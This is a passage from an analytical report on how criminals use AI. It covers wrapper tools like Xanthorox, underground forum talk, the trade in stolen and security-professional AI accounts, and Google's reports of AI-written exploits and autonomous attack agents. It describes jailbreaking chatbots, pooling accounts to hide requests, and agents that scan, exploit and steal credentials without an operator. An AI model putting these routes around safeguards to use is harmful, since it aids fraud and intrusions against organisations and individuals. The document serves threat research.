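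The drawback is that the seller depends on a company that doesn't want his business. He has to avoid attracting its attention, which limits what he can offer. Sancho and colleagues suspected this was why Xanthorox had no working internet access, since Google might have noticed a customer's model browsing criminal websites. To serve many customers, the seller also needs a steady supply of API keys, and GTIG linked this need to a black market in stolen keys.

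A provider can unintentionally disable a wrapper by retiring the model it runs on. In January 2024, OpenAI retired two old models in favor of newer ones, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. By March, only four of the nine tools Lin and colleagues had tested were still running.

Xanthorox was harder to shut down, perhaps because it used several providers. Forescout found it still on sale in 2026 and asked the seller which version would suit its tests. He recommended a subscription at $8,000 a year, or $2,800 for a one-month trial. As proof of quality, he pointed to malware that a customer had supposedly made with Xanthorox. The customer wrote so much like the seller that Forescout suspected they were the same person.

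The seller conceded that nobody should expect Xanthorox to outperform the leading AI companies' models. Forescout could find no reviews of the tool and decided not to buy it. The seller told the company that no other customer had asked for reviews and that reviews attracted unwanted attention. He also claimed to have four customers on the $8,000 plan.

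## What criminals say and do with AI

To learn whether criminals use the tools on sale, which hands-on tests can't show, researchers have read posts on underground forums and investigators have examined the traces that hackers leave behind. The investigations are more reliable than the forum posts, which contain a lot of boasting, but they cover far fewer people.

### What forum members talk about

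Sophos' *AI in the underground* covers discussions and advertisements on underground forums in the first months of 2026. Many members wanted to use AI but didn't know how, so they asked each other for help with everything from getting access to a model to getting past its safeguards. Since January, Sophos has also seen more people trying to hire "AI prompt engineers", specialists who would use AI on their behalf.

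Having to hire a specialist to run a chatbot doesn't fit well with the idea that AI makes up for a lack of skill. The person hiring is still missing a skill, although prompting is probably easier to learn than writing malware.

Sophos also described four tools that forum members promoted in March and April 2026, without validating what the members claimed for them:

- a marketplace for stolen company data, which supposedly uses machine learning to pick out the valuable parts
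- Apex AI, a tool for carding, hacking and writing malware (possibly the APEX AI that Trellix found)
- a free security-testing assistant that runs on the user's own computer
- an updated copy of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulating attacks, with a connection to Anthropic's Claude

Only Apex AI resembles the branded tools in Google's survey. The security-testing assistant was legitimate software that the person posting about it encouraged others to misuse. Sophos chose these examples to show variety, so they don't indicate how common each type is. Sophos thought sellers often used the AI label to stand out, even when the AI added convenience rather than a new way to attack.

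Many forum members were sceptical. Some told fellow members to rely on their own skills, while others worried that AI would take their paid work writing malware. Sophos found advertisements for voice bots that make fraudulent phone calls, but judged that only a limited number of criminals had adopted generative AI to deceive people.

In *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, the security company ReliaQuest found that branded tools had become less important and that most criminals try to get what they can from existing models. Many now accept uncensored open-weight models as good enough, putting up with weaker models in return for privacy and reliability. One Russian-speaking forum member said censorship had made OpenAI's GPT models "unusable for a long time now".

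ReliaQuest argued that even imperfect safeguards are useful because they push criminals towards weaker models. That seems right, although the benefit shrinks as the free models improve. ReliaQuest gave no counts, so its "many" is an impression from the posts its analysts read. Some of its own examples suggest the opposite. One member insisted that the only stable option was a leading commercial model, used through a special account for security professionals.

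### The Cambridge study

The most systematic evidence comes from CrimeBB, which the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre maintains. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting an AI to write a program from a plain-language description). They kept the 97,895 threads started between 1 November 2022 (ChatGPT came out that month) and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads into topics. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

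Hughes and colleagues found a lot of curiosity about "Dark AI", their term for products like WormGPT. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and pasted in chats to show that a tool would discuss crime. Very few wrote about whether the tools were useful, and many of those who did were unimpressed. The researchers saw no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used these tools to learn hacking or, as a beginner, to write working software.

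Beginners had less need for AI because the forums already offer ready-made scripts, many of them free. AI-written code also breaks, and a beginner can't tell which part broke or what to ask for next. When one member posted a method for using a chatbot to hide malware from antivirus software, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, threat analysts should celebrate, because they could do their jobs in an hour a day. Hughes and colleagues also point out that people join these forums partly for the company, and a chatbot that teaches someone to hack can't offer them a place in a community.

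Members who could already program benefited more from AI. They used it much as other programmers do, to fix errors and write routine code, which rarely required a jailbreak. Many of their success stories were about legitimate jobs or hobbies. AI had a bigger effect on crimes that need large amounts of passable text, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams.

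The researchers also concluded, somewhat to their surprise, that safeguards were working. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week.

Hughes and colleagues accept the objection that successful criminals have good reasons to keep quiet. But they argue that anyone with a reliable method would gain status and customers by showing it off, and that members did post such evidence about the kinds of crime where AI was making a difference. This is a good argument about sellers and people seeking status, but a weaker one about a beginner who has quietly started making money and has nothing to sell.

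Hughes and colleagues say that discussion of Dark AI has declined since early 2024, but KELA's count of mentions tripled that year. The two monitor different sources, and a few sellers reposting the same advertisement could inflate a count of mentions. Even so, it would be unwise to rely heavily on either trend.

The study's main results also predate 2026, when AI models became much better at hacking. Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. About 77,000 of these came from the last seven months, compared with 98,000 from the previous 37. If they searched the same sources in the same way, forum members started threads mentioning AI about four times as fast in those seven months as before.

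*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud, found a similar pattern. It divides posts on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages of a fraud. Most of the talk about AI was in the Capability stage, before any fraud takes place. Only 8 of more than 1,000 events in Execution and Extraction, the stages of committing the fraud and getting the money out, involved AI. The study concludes that this only partly supports the common claim that AI lowers barriers to cybercrime. However, a fraudster who had a chatbot write his emails might well describe the fraud without mentioning the chatbot.

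### The trade in AI accounts

Forum members buy and sell access to mainstream AI. Hughes and colleagues found a lively trade in chatbot accounts, and Sophos saw two newcomers offering cheap API keys or access to several models. Both quickly attracted interest, and other members vouched for them.

Some of the most expensive accounts come from programmes that AI companies run for verified security professionals, who get fewer refusals because their work involves studying attacks. ReliaQuest found a seller who first offered these accounts for $140 and later for as much as $600, citing "high demand". Another member claimed to have paid someone $500 for one. A copycat WormGPT cost $15 or $50 a month. ReliaQuest couldn't verify the seller's claims, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate demand. But if people do pay these prices, they value a leading model with fewer restrictions far more than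 a criminal brand name.

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that average underground prices for AI accounts had more than doubled that year. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin among the accounts in demand. Google attributed the rise to demand, but prices would also rise if AI companies got better at closing stolen accounts. Even at twice the price, the cheapest stolen accounts in Halcyon's survey would still cost little.

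Thieves have adapted to the demand. Mitchell reports that some malware that used to collect browser passwords now also searches for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes criminals who hijack accounts or exploit free-trial credits and then resell the access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' fraudulent cloud bills from such thefts in the hundreds of thousands.

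The trade in stolen AI accounts is good evidence that forum members want mainstream AI, but weaker evidence that they use it to commit crimes. Hughes and colleagues found that many members wanted a cheap premium account because they were hitting their usage limits. Some buyers presumably use their stolen accounts for the same things as other users.

### What Google saw hackers do

GTIG's reports from 2026 contain better evidence of behaviour. They draw on the casework of Mandiant, the Google unit that organisations call in after a break-in, and on activity that Google detects in its own products.

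In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which had previously highlighted AI tools sold in the underground, said it still saw both state-backed and criminal hackers using commercial models. They got access on a large scale by pooling many accounts behind one connection and opening new accounts automatically. This hid who was making the requests and let hackers exploit free trials. Both groups that GTIG described in detail were linked to China's government, so it's less clear how many ordinary criminals do this.

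The May report also described several prominent criminal groups that were planning to break into many systems at once using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The flaw was in a popular program for managing servers, and it let an intruder who had a valid username and password skip the second login step, such as entering a code sent to a phone. GTIG alerted the makers and may have stopped the attack before it began.

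GTIG had "high confidence" that AI had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the AI had apparently made up. This is decent evidence that AI wrote the code, but weaker evidence that AI helped find the flaw, since a person could have spotted it and asked a model to write the exploit. GTIG didn't identify the model but didn't believe it was Gemini.

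The September report described a faster attack, in which a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker used an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of prepared instructions. The AI agents then did the scanning and fixed problems without an operator. These tools are ordinary, but the attacker probably wasn't a beginner, because they had already got into the cloud systems and knew what to put in the instructions.

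By November, GTIG was seeing hackers use free, open-source agent frameworks, which connect AI models to hacking tools so that the models can work through the steps of an attack. Security professionals use the same software to test systems with the owner's permission. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the users included financially motivated criminals and suspected Chinese spies. On 13 November, the FBI warned that hackers had been using one of these frameworks, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August.

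GTIG also found a server running a system called exploit_agent, which needed no human involvement. It compared popular web software before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. It used several leading commercial models as well as locally run ones. The operator left notes in Russian and seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. One script removed other attackers' backdoors, which is typical of criminals who want a hacked machine to themselves. Google didn't attribute the system to a particular group or state.

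*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) quotes GTIG on the "low barrier to entry" for such frameworks. GTIG made much the same claim about the branded tools in November 2025. The claim is more convincing for the frameworks, because they are free and GTIG has seen hackers use them in real intrusions.

AI tools still don't turn everyone into a capable hacker. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Many people can now apparently produce something that looks like an exploit but can't tell whether it works.

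### The forecast a year later

GTIG's forecast that AI use would become common among criminals appears to have been right. GTIG based the forecast partly on the underground tools, but those tools seem to have contributed little to criminals' adoption of AI.

Nobody has measured how much criminal AI use goes through each route. In the September and November cases, the attackers used a coding chatbot and a mix of commercial and local models. The model in the May case is unknown. Google did not link any of the three cases to a branded tool like those it had surveyed. The routes also overlap, because a branded tool may be a wrapper, as Xanthorox was.

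The branded tools may matter little. Forum members ask for them but rarely report success with them, and they can get mainstream accounts or free models instead. Skilled criminals have little use for a wrapper when they can connect their own software to a better model.

The other reading is that the tools serve beginners whom investigators rarely identify. Someone who loses $300 to a fake bank message won't call in Mandiant, as a company might after a serious break-in. Even if an investigator saw the message, it would contain little to show whether WormGPT or ChatGPT had written it. The beginners Sophos observed, who struggled to get access to a model at all, are also the people most likely to pay for a ready-made chat window. Rapid7 calls some of the services "little more than repackaged public models", but says that others are useful and that the demand is real.

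The first reading has better support, at least for hacking. Mandiant may not see beginners, but they are easy to find on forums, where they ask for help and free access. If the branded tools were turning many of them into capable hackers, Hughes and colleagues should have found at least a few who said so. The first reading is less certain for fraud, because a tool only has to write a passable message and a satisfied customer has no reason to post about it.

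Google's view is also incomplete, because it can see what people ask Gemini but not what they ask other companies' models, unless an investigation turns up the evidence. It sees least when criminals run uncensored open-weight models on their own computers, which ReliaQuest thinks is becoming more common. Google's reports may therefore exaggerate the role of commercial models compared with free ones. They could also miss some use of branded tools for the same reason, although a tool that secretly ran on Gemini would leave traces in Google's records.
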